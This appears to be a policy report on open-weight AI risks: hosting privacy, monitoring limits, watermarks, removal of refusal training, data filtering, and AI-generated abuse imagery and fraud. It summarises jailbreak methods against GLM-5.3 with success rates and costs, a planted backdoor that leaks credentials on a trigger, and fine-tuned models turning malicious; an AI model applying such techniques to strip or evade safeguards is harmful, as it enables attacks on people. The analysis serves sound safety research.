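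Anthropic's distillation findings show how much a company hosting open-weight models can see. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from Kimi customers to Claude over ten days and kept some of the answers to train its own models. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, had submitted surveillance-camera footage of a single person for analysis. The customer thought only Kimi was processing the data, but Anthropic could see it too. Anthropic says that Xiaomi similarly saved conversations with its MiMo models, many of which had come through services that route requests to different models, so three companies may have handled the same conversation. People who choose an open-weight model for privacy get that privacy only if they run the model themselves.

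Renting a server falls in between. The rental company knows who pays and how heavily the customer uses the processors, but it would have to look inside the rented machine to read the requests. This matters most for the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, which few individuals can run at home. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. A group with its own servers can avoid outside hosts, but most individuals can get full privacy only with the smaller models that fit on consumer hardware.

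### Who else could observe local use

Before a model can run at home, someone has to download it. The site that offers the file can record the visitor's internet address and, if it requires a login, the account. The internet provider normally sees which site the customer visited and how much data came back, but encryption hides the contents. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 17 GB, less than many video games. If the customer uses a virtual private network, which relays encrypted traffic through another server, the provider can't see which site it was. If someone copies the file from a friend's drive instead, neither the site nor the provider has a record of the new user.

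Once the model file is on the computer, the network provider cannot see the model being used unless the user connects it to online tools or makes it available to other devices. Some people accidentally leave their home servers open to strangers, but a monitoring system could not rely on such set-up mistakes.

Operating system makers have much better access. Microsoft, Apple and Google could write software that detects model files and when a program loads one, and that reads the text on the screen or in memory. Antivirus programs already search computers for known malicious files in a similar way. App store operators also know who has installed an app for local models, but a list of those people would include everyone who uses the app to summarise notes or practise a language. To learn what someone asks the model, a company would have to read the conversations.

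Chip makers are in a weaker position to monitor use. Nvidia also writes the driver, the software through which programs use its graphics cards. A driver could probably detect that a language model is running, because the card reads the same gigabytes of weights for every token. But the pattern would be much the same whether the model was writing a recipe or a password-stealing program. Reconstructing the text from the card's memory would amount to reading the user's conversations and would raise the same objections.

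Anyone who wants to avoid these checks can use a Linux system without the scanning software, or keep an old computer offline. The remaining traces are the model file, any saved conversations and temporary data on the drive, and investigators need the machine itself to find them. The user's later actions are easier to detect, because a phishing email reaches the victim's mail provider and a fraudulent payment reaches a bank, whichever model the user prepared them with.

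### The cost of scanning private devices

Scanning works best when it searches for exact copies of known files. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Requests to a language model are mostly new text, so a scanner has no list to compare them with. It could look for the model files instead, but possessing an open-weight model is generally legal, and compressing the file again changes its fingerprint.

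The scanner would therefore have to judge the meaning of private conversations, most of them innocent. Even a very accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms, because serious misuse is rare. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 50 million people run local models and 1,000 of them are planning serious harm. Over a year, the scanner flags 95% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

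- dangerous users flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- innocent users flagged: 49,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 50,000
- share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ 50,950 ≈ 1.9%

The scanner would flag about 53 innocent people for every dangerous one. If each case took an investigator ten hours, checking every flagged user would occupy about 300 people full-time. The scanner would also miss 50 of the dangerous users.

An error rate of 0.1% per person per year is also hard to achieve. If each person sends 1,000 requests a year, the scanner must make no more than about one mistake per million requests. If the error rate were 100 times lower, the scanner would flag 500 innocent people, and about two thirds of its flags would be correct. But dangerous users have the strongest reason to switch the scanner off. If half of them did in the original example, the share of correct flags would fall to 0.9%.

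Hosted services face the same problem of rare misuse, but their mistakes usually do less harm. When Fable 5's classifier wrongly stops a user, a weaker model answers instead. If a scanner on a home computer reported people to the authorities, a mistaken report could lead to a police investigation. It would also send private text to strangers, which many people run models locally to avoid.

Governments could later extend such a scanner to other material, such as political writing, and criminals could attack the channel it uses to send reports. Apple met similar objections in 2021, when it announced that iPhones would compare photos with known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. It dropped the plan in 2022. Matching photos to known images is much easier than judging the purpose of a conversation.

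### Watermarks, signatures and download counts

A watermark in text is a hidden statistical pattern that software can detect. Anthropic is adding one to new Claude models to comply with the European Union's AI Act (Anthropic, *How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). When a model has several equally natural ways to continue a sentence, a secret key influences the choice, according to the Free Press Journal. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the choices fit the pattern more often than they would by chance.

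In a simplified version, the key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at each step, and the program favours one group. Human writing would match the favoured group about half the time. If watermarked text matches it 70% of the time, a passage with 200 free choices would have 140 matches, which human text would reach by chance about once in 100 million passages. A passage with 20 choices would have 14 matches, which human text would reach about 6% of the time. Short passages therefore provide weak evidence. Factual passages do too, because they leave fewer ways to phrase a sentence.

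Anthropic's key detects only Claude's watermark, so a negative result doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, as Android Authority reports. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person could carry the mark if Claude only tidied or translated it, so a positive result doesn't prove that Claude came up with the ideas.

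Watermarks are much less useful for catching misuse when models run locally. The program that runs the model chooses each token, and the user can pick a program that adds no watermark. Developers can try to train the watermark into the weights instead, but Tse and colleagues note that users can remove it by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights. Bengio and colleagues write that people can also remove, forge or weaken watermarks with fairly simple changes to the text. Watermarks therefore mostly identify text from people who use a hosted model and don't try to hide it.

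Model provenance means knowing where a model file came from and who has changed it. A developer can attach a cryptographic signature, a code calculated from the file with a secret key. If anyone alters even one weight, the signature won't match. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend checking the signature before testing a model's behaviour, because tests may miss a hidden change. Help Net Security cites an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small Qwen model, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When given a certain trigger in a coding program, the model disclosed the project's login details.

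A signature protects people who want the original model. The developer can't use it to find out who runs the file, and someone who has removed the safeguards doesn't need a valid signature. Signatures are also less helpful at home than in a company, because home users often download versions compressed by third parties, which the developer's signature doesn't cover.

Download counts give some idea of a model's popularity. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. The number of new users may differ, because one company may download the same file many times and a whole office may share a single download. The model takes up almost 60 GB at 4 bits, more than any gaming card holds, so many of the copies probably went to servers. The count also doesn't show what people do with the model.

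Researchers can learn more from the modified models that people upload. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that users have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. But researchers can only count models that people share openly, so these figures leave out any that someone modifies at home and keeps there.

### Why a release cannot be reversed

A hosting company can withdraw a model in a day. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to it and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. The suspension shut out people who had done nothing wrong, but it worked because every request had to go through servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off.

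Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, because the copies are on other people's machines.

Many users would probably install a corrected version, just as many replace an old model when a better one comes out. Companies that have built products on the old version might wait, because a new version can break those products. People who use the model to cause harm have no reason to install a version that is less useful to them.

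Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't rely on filters and bans after release. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages. A developer could first offer a model only through its own servers, watch for unexpected uses, and publish the weights later if no serious problems appear. During the first stage, the developer can still change the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights.

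## How well safeguards built into the weights survive modification

Most open-weight language models have refusal training, but anyone with the weights can remove it for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model have mostly failed too, because a little more training brings it back. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, at least for biology. No known method stops a determined person with enough data and computing power, so the defences differ mainly in how much work they take to overcome.

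### Why refusal training is easy to undo

A model acquires its knowledge and its refusals at different stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, which can include chemistry textbooks, computer code and security manuals. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. This makes the model more likely to begin its response with a refusal when a request looks harmful, but the weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer.

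Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe fine-tuning as usually adding a minimal "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps. Further training can remove the wrapper, and the old abilities then return quickly.

Users can often get past the refusals without changing the weights at all. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested three methods on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for Anthropic. The model refused when they asked it outright to attack a critical system in a simulated world. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, lists what happened when they tried each method 50 times:

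| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Possible with hosted Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the attack is a security exercise | 64% | Yes, but Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | No |
| Removing the refusals from the weights | 100% | No |

The first figure comes from only 50 attempts, so it could be off by about 13 percentage points. The second method works because once the model's reasoning begins with a decision to go ahead, a refusal is no longer the most likely continuation. A company hosting the model can prevent users from writing the start of its reasoning, but someone running the model on their own computer controls the software and can write whatever they like there.

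Refusals also depend on whether a request looks malicious. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused in ten longer tasks that had no stated malicious purpose and involved building working attacks on known software flaws. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not test versions with the refusals removed.

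### What removal costs

Abliteration means changing a model's weights to remove its refusals. Anthropic's attempt on GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400, according to Vonk. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200, which is about a quarter of the price of an RTX 5090 gaming card.

Before the change, GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused about 3% and 2% on two of three benchmarks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Vonk's upper figure of 12% presumably comes from the third. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a single refusal rate of 6%, which matches the average of the three, and 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The altered GLM-5.3 did about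 as well as the original on science questions, which suggests that refusals and knowledge are not closely linked in the weights.

Someone has to remove the safeguards only once per model. Several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, adding to the thousands of text models with disabled safeguards already online. According to Tom's Hardware, people make such versions mainly for simulated attacks in security testing, but anyone can download and use them. GLM-5.3 is too large for home computers, but people running smaller models can often download an already modified version instead of removing the refusals themselves.

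Anthropic accuses Z.ai of releasing GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". The unmodified model refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, and Vonk notes that Z.ai says it held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety tests and strengthen the model. The accusation is fair if a safeguard counts as meaningful only when users can't remove it, but by that standard no open-weight model that relies on refusal training has meaningful safeguards.

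### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, so researchers have tried to remove it. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove a finished model's knowledge of one topic and keep the rest. Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards hard to reverse. In one version, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights until those attacks are less effective.

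Researchers often measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. Developers of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, even the best hold for only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens.

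The two sets of figures use different units, which makes the contradiction look larger than it is. With 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so some of the original claims may have been accurate for the attacks the developers tried. Other results are clearer. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. So few examples could hardly teach a model a whole field, so unlearning must have only suppressed most of the knowledge and left it in the weights.

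Attackers can also choose the method that a defence handles worst. They can vary the training data, the size of each adjustment and the number of steps, and a model that withstands one combination may fail against another. Defences that resist modification better tend to damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues left a tamper-resistant method called TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate. In earlier tests, it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

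### Safeguards lost by accident

People can remove safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose. A company might train it on product manuals, or a hobbyist might train it on novels. This data rarely includes harmful requests, so nothing in the training preserves the model's refusals as its weights change.

Circuit breaking is a kind of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal calculations when the text concerns a forbidden topic. O'Brien and colleagues used it to suppress knowledge of weapons-related biology in a model with 6.9 billion weights, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The safeguard quickly stopped working. An attacker could disable it the same way, without having to find any text about dangerous biology.

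Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behaviour that isn't in the fine-tuning data. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

Casper and colleagues list other common changes that can also make a model less safe, including quantisation, merging several models into one and pruning (deleting some of the weights). Most people who run larger models at home use quantised files, so the refusal rates that a developer publishes for the original may not apply exactly to their copies. Researchers have not yet tested how well tamper-resistant safeguards hold up when attackers make these changes deliberately.

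An organisation can catch accidental losses of safeguards by repeating its safety tests after each change to the model. It will usually have little to compare its results with, because developers seldom publish tests of modified versions. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Filtering the training data

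The most durable safeguards so far are in models that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms that a language model had drawn from about 24,000 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier then judged the rest by their meaning, so that a harmless article that mentioned pathogens could stay in. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, which was about 8% of the documents in the main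 training phase.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover topics close to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right without any knowledge of biology, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

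The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models remained substantially resistant, and for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not raise their scores, because there was no suppressed knowledge to bring back.

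Teaching the models false information did not improve on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology texts to include errors, then added these texts to the training data. The false texts often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing the right answers.

These were small models with modest abilities. The unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, and the researchers stopped training it there to save computing power for the filtering experiments. Commercial developers use far more data. Qwen2.5-72B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, over 30 times as many as these models, so a filter that missed the same share of dangerous documents would let through over 30 times as much dangerous text. Larger models may also learn more from each document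 they see. A developer who discovers at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much might have to start again.

Evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's filtering proved ineffective in its own worst-case tests of gpt-oss. They conclude that the details of a filter may matter a great deal, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing the filter used, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's filter was too weak or the method works less well on large models.

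Filtering also does little to stop a model from using information that the user provides. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with Claude's help, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods together covered more attacks than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summaries.

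On a home computer, a filtered model could get the missing information from a web search or a folder of papers. O'Brien and colleagues expect a model to add little in such cases, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it. This argument is less convincing for a beginner who doesn't understand the paper, since a model could explain it, but a beginner also has to know what to look for. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be worse at finding relevant papers as well as at answering from memory. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

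### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best for knowledge that a model rarely needs for other tasks. A model can write software, translate letters and solve equations without knowledge of which mutations help a virus spread between mammals. Removing that knowledge mainly disadvantages a small group, such as virologists and vaccine researchers, who could still use a hosted model that has it if the provider checks users' identities.

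In computer security, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to understand how the program handles memory and unexpected data. Filtering the training data could remove published attack programs and guides to breaking into networks, but removing programming itself would ruin the model for one of its most common uses. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because the skills that make a model valuable to customers also help attackers.

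A model might also work out the missing techniques from the remaining training data. Language models can combine scattered information into knowledge that no single document contains. Casper and colleagues therefore ask whether harmless data alone could give a model dangerous abilities. The risk seems greater for hacking than for biology, because a model can write an attack, run it on a test machine and learn from the error message, whereas checking an idea in biology usually takes a laboratory.

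The difference between biology and hacking is one of degree. Some biological knowledge serves both vaccines and weapons, and a security filter could still remove step-by-step instructions that a beginner would copy. But it would do little against a model that programs well enough to work out its own attacks, as GLM-5.3 does.

Filtering also works poorly against simple behaviours. A model can write an insult with only ordinary language and some idea of what offends people. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems better at preventing complex harms, such as help with weapons, than at preventing offensive text. Refusing harmful requests is a habit rather than a body of knowledge, so filtering the training data does not make it durable. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has also failed to produce durable safeguards for some very narrow scientific topics. They consider it most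 promising for removing a whole field of science or engineering.

### Modular training

A developer who filters the training data has to train a second model for customers who need the missing knowledge. Modular training could avoid that expense by concentrating knowledge of a sensitive topic in a separate part of the weights. The developer could then offer the complete model to approved users on its own servers and publish a version without that part.

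In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said that its research with the technology company AE Studio on modular training strategies might help make such models safer. Anthropic called the research promising but gave no results, so the statement is not evidence that the method works better or worse than filtering.

Modular training would match filtering only if nearly all of the dangerous knowledge ended up in the part that the developer removes. If some of it spread to the rest of the model, a short round of fine-tuning might restore it, as happens after unlearning. Users could still supply missing information in the prompt. Hacking skill would remain difficult to separate, because the weights that help a model repair a program also help it attack one.

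### What "durable" can mean

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A durable safeguard is therefore one that makes harmful changes so expensive or difficult that few people manage them.

The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor hours. Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3 imply a price of about $2 per hour. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, that gives the following costs:

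| Safeguard | Fine-tuning withstood | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Many forms of refusal training and unlearning | Dozens of steps, here 50 | $0.34 |
| The best tamper-resistant training in outside tests | Several hundred steps, here 500 | $3.40 |
| Filtered training data | About 10,000 steps | $68 |

Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion weights would cost about four times as much, because each step takes about four times as many calculations. Even at that size, the fine-tuning that a filtered model is estimated to withstand would cost less than $300 in computing. Restoring the knowledge could cost much more, because the researchers stopped their attack before it succeeded, after using only about 0.06% as much text as the original training.

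Finding the right data may be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing. An attacker can remove refusals without knowing any biology, but restoring knowledge that a filter has kept out of the model requires collecting accurate texts on the right topics. The people who most need a model's help are the least able to judge those texts. *Deep Ignorance* started with a collection that specialists had already assembled. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be in practice.

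Data filtering therefore offers real protection against a beginner working alone. It offers less once people share modified models, because one person with the skill and money can restore the missing knowledge and upload the result. Beginners can then download that model as easily as the original.

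## Sexual abuse imagery and fraud made with small local models

The best-documented harm from local models is sexual imagery of children and of non-consenting adults. Making these images does not require frontier capabilities. Image models have run on gaming graphics cards since 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that generate pictures from written descriptions. Fraud with local models is much harder to document because investigators can rarely tell from a scam message which program wrote it.

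### Image models on gaming cards

Stable Diffusion's developers added random noise to pictures and trained the model to remove it, so the finished model can start from pure noise and work towards a picture that fits a text prompt. The widely used version 1.5 has about a billion weights, which take up 2 GB at 16 bits each. Flux, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, has 12 billion weights, or about 6 GB at 4 bits each.

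Users can adapt these models with add-ons, most of which use a fine-tuning method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each of these is a small extra file that changes the model's output without altering the original weights. Many add-ons are harmless, such as those that imitate a watercolour style, but others reproduce a particular person's face and body. The files are easy to share and work offline.

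Filtering the training data probably protects less here than in biology, because an add-on only has to teach the model what one person looks like.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts may legally view child sexual abuse imagery to have it removed, began monitoring AI-generated material in 2023. The table combines figures from the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* with the 2026 figure from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 2024 figure for still images is the foundation's two-year total minus the other entries.

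| AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | Not included in the figures |
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not included in the figures |

Videos increased more than 260-fold in 2025, but the number of still images fell by about a third. The total therefore grew by only 14% (Euronews, *Infinite violations*, 2026). Developers released several open-weight video models that year, and the foundation's analysts say offenders started using them immediately. Some offenders may have switched from pictures to videos, although the foundation doesn't record this. The number of still images then rose again, with almost as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2024.

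These figures count what analysts found, which depends partly on where they searched and what the public reported. They include only images realistic enough to pass for photographs. The foundation counts cartoons and other obviously artificial images separately, and recorded 82 in 2025. One person may also generate many images of the same child, so the totals are a poor measure of the number of offenders or victims.

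The count probably misses a growing share of the material. Analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says it is fake, according to Euronews, and newer models make fewer mistakes. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that the charity's experts can often identify a fake only because they know the child and that the scene never happened. The charity also cannot see images that stay on a private computer or travel through encrypted networks.

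The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI-generated pictures made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025. But AI-generated videos were more often extreme, with 65% falling into the most severe of UK law's three categories of abuse imagery, compared with 43% of other videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images.

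Many of these images harm real people. Analysts found free add-ons that offenders had trained on abuse images of a woman the foundation calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties and was abused between the ages of three and eight. Anyone with one of these add-ons can make new images of her abuse.

Children also report suspected fakes of themselves to Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, which received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026 and 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some may involve ordinary photo editing instead of AI. By the end of June, analysts had confirmed abuse material in 268 reports involving suspected fakes, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

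### Which tools offenders use

The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate abuse imagery. Its evidence comes largely from dark web forums. Members warn each other against hosted image generators because the companies running them could store requests and trace users, and some forums ban people who try to use one. In December 2025, analysts found 202 model add-ons on a single forum, including some that reproduce the likenesses of known abuse victims and child actors.

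Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for this purpose, but they cite the foundation's earlier research, so their paper does not independently confirm it. Neither source gives the share of images that offenders made on their own machines. Forum members who worry about surveillance are more likely than other offenders to avoid hosted services.

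Other people use websites and apps that require no skill. The foundation found companion sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and generated illegal images alongside them. Members of the public had reached the sites through ads on mainstream social media. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Investigators identified 11 boys who had made or passed on the pictures.

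Such an app may run an open-weight model on its operator's server. Its users would then be using a hosted service, but the model's developer could not see or stop their requests. The share of this imagery made with open-weight models may therefore be much larger than the share made on home computers.

This also helps reconcile two of the foundation's statements. It says that single applications can now produce abuse imagery with minimal effort, but also that many of the images its analysts see come from powerful hardware and techniques that take months to master. A teenager using an app needs much less skill than an experienced forum member does, and the forum member has more reason to work locally.

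### Add-on models of real people

The most detailed study of shared add-ons is *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of two public websites, Hugging Face and Civitai. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, it found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", almost all meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024.

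Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The researchers link the jump to Flux's better images and to the ease of adapting it. They also examined about 15,000 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on the two sites. Some 2,000 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those people were women. Not all were famous, and one woman depicted by a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

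Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). The researchers suspect some uploaders hid a sexual purpose to comply with the site's rules. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures themselves, and nobody can count what users made at home.

According to tutorials cited in the study, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory can train an add-on in as little as 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues describe this as within reach of a consumer laptop, which slightly overstates how accessible it is, since only the most expensive gaming machines have that much graphics memory. But one person with such a machine can supply others. A single user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

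Both sites already had rules against some of this material. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it showed, but seemed to act mainly on complaints. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but did not prohibit the models that could make them. It enforced its rules about children more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child abuse imagery, and the researchers found no models there for realistic pictures of minors.

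In May 2025, after the study period, Civitai banned all models of real people, which closed the gap for adults. Within weeks, users had uploaded thousands of the removed models to Hugging Face. The ban made the files harder to find and removed the audience that rewarded people for making them, but it did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

### Fraud, impersonation and harassment

Small language models have been good enough for fraud for some time. A message that claims to come from a bank or a relative takes a few hundred words of ordinary prose. At 100 tokens per second, one gaming card could write about 29,000 messages of 300 tokens each in a day. A fraudster is more likely to run out of working email accounts or ways to receive the money than to run out of text. Models that imitate a voice from a short recording can also run on a laptop.

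There is no reliable way to separate AI-assisted fraud that used local models from fraud that used hosted ones. Companies that host models publish reports on the misuse they detect, such as an Iranian phishing operation that Anthropic found. A group that did the same work with a local model would not appear in these reports. Most well-described cases therefore involve hosted models, regardless of which kind criminals use more. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, which shows that such tools exist but not how often they succeed.

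An image file may name the model, software and add-ons that produced it, although users can delete this information, as the Internet Watch Foundation notes. A phishing email contains nothing comparable, and the victim of a fake phone call may not even have a recording. Investigators usually need the sender's computer to find out which model was involved, unless the sender left a watermark in place or used a hosted model whose provider kept a log.

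Harassment with fake nudes is common enough to show up in surveys. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image) of someone connected with their school. In another, 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. Neither figure separates images made with apps from those made with local models, but apps seem more likely in schools because they work on a phone and require no set-up.

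Extortion is less well documented. The Internet Watch Foundation worries that gangs who already blackmail young people over real intimate pictures will turn to fakes, because they would no longer have to persuade victims to send real ones. This warning doesn't establish how many gangs do so.

### Laws against the tools

Ordinary abuse-imagery laws apply to pictures, but the UK has also criminalised the tools that make them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it illegal to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply "a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The wording seems to exclude an ordinary image model that someone could misuse, but an add-on trained on abuse images would fall within it.

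The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence did not take effect immediately. On 25 August, the official online text of Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still labelled the section "prospective", which means that it has never come into force or has no start date yet. Some of the Act's other offences began on 29 June, and many more were awaiting regulations, according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences*. Free Press Journal nevertheless describes adapting a model for this purpose as already illegal.

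The Act also removes an obstacle to safety testing. A developer who tests whether a model can produce abuse imagery risks breaking the law if it does. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that ministers will be able to permit suitable organisations to possess illegal image generators for testing. But the Internet Watch Foundation points out that companies have no legal duty to run these tests.

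A separate UK offence covers tools for generating intimate images of adults. It applies to individuals as well as companies, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), which also describes a new duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* lists possession among the banned acts for child abuse image generators, but not for adult intimate image generators. Someone who only keeps an adult image generator at home may therefore not be committing the offence that covers those tools.

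The European Union has added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse material to its AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. The Act mainly regulates companies and professional users, and its duties for users don't apply to individuals using AI for purely personal purposes. The ban is therefore likely to affect the operator of a nudify app much more than someone running a model at home.

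Reaching home users is a matter for criminal law, where the EU has made less progress. AI-generated abuse imagery is not illegal in every member state. A proposed revision of the Child Sexual Abuse Directive would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed to produce such imagery. Negotiators were still discussing the text in March 2026. In October, the Internet Watch Foundation again called for action in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026).

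The United States has no federal law specifically against the tools. Prosecutors can charge people who produce AI-generated abuse images under child abuse laws if a real child appears in them, or under obscenity laws if the images are entirely artificial.

### Whether possession offences reach private use

No one can be convicted under Section 72 until it comes into force, so the evidence comes from cases under older offences concerning the images themselves. In 2024, a court in Bolton, England, sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for crimes that included making and selling abuse images based on photographs of real children. Police caught him after he offered his services to an undercover officer. The same year, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man who had allegedly made thousands of images with Stable Diffusion. Instagram had reported his account for sending some of them to a 15-year-old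 boy.

Police found both men because they had contacted other people. Investigators can't find someone this way if that person generates images alone and shares nothing, and these cases don't show how many people do so. South Korea criminalised possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes after a wave of abuse in 2024 that affected more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Offenders there had also shared the images, through Telegram groups. More than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers.

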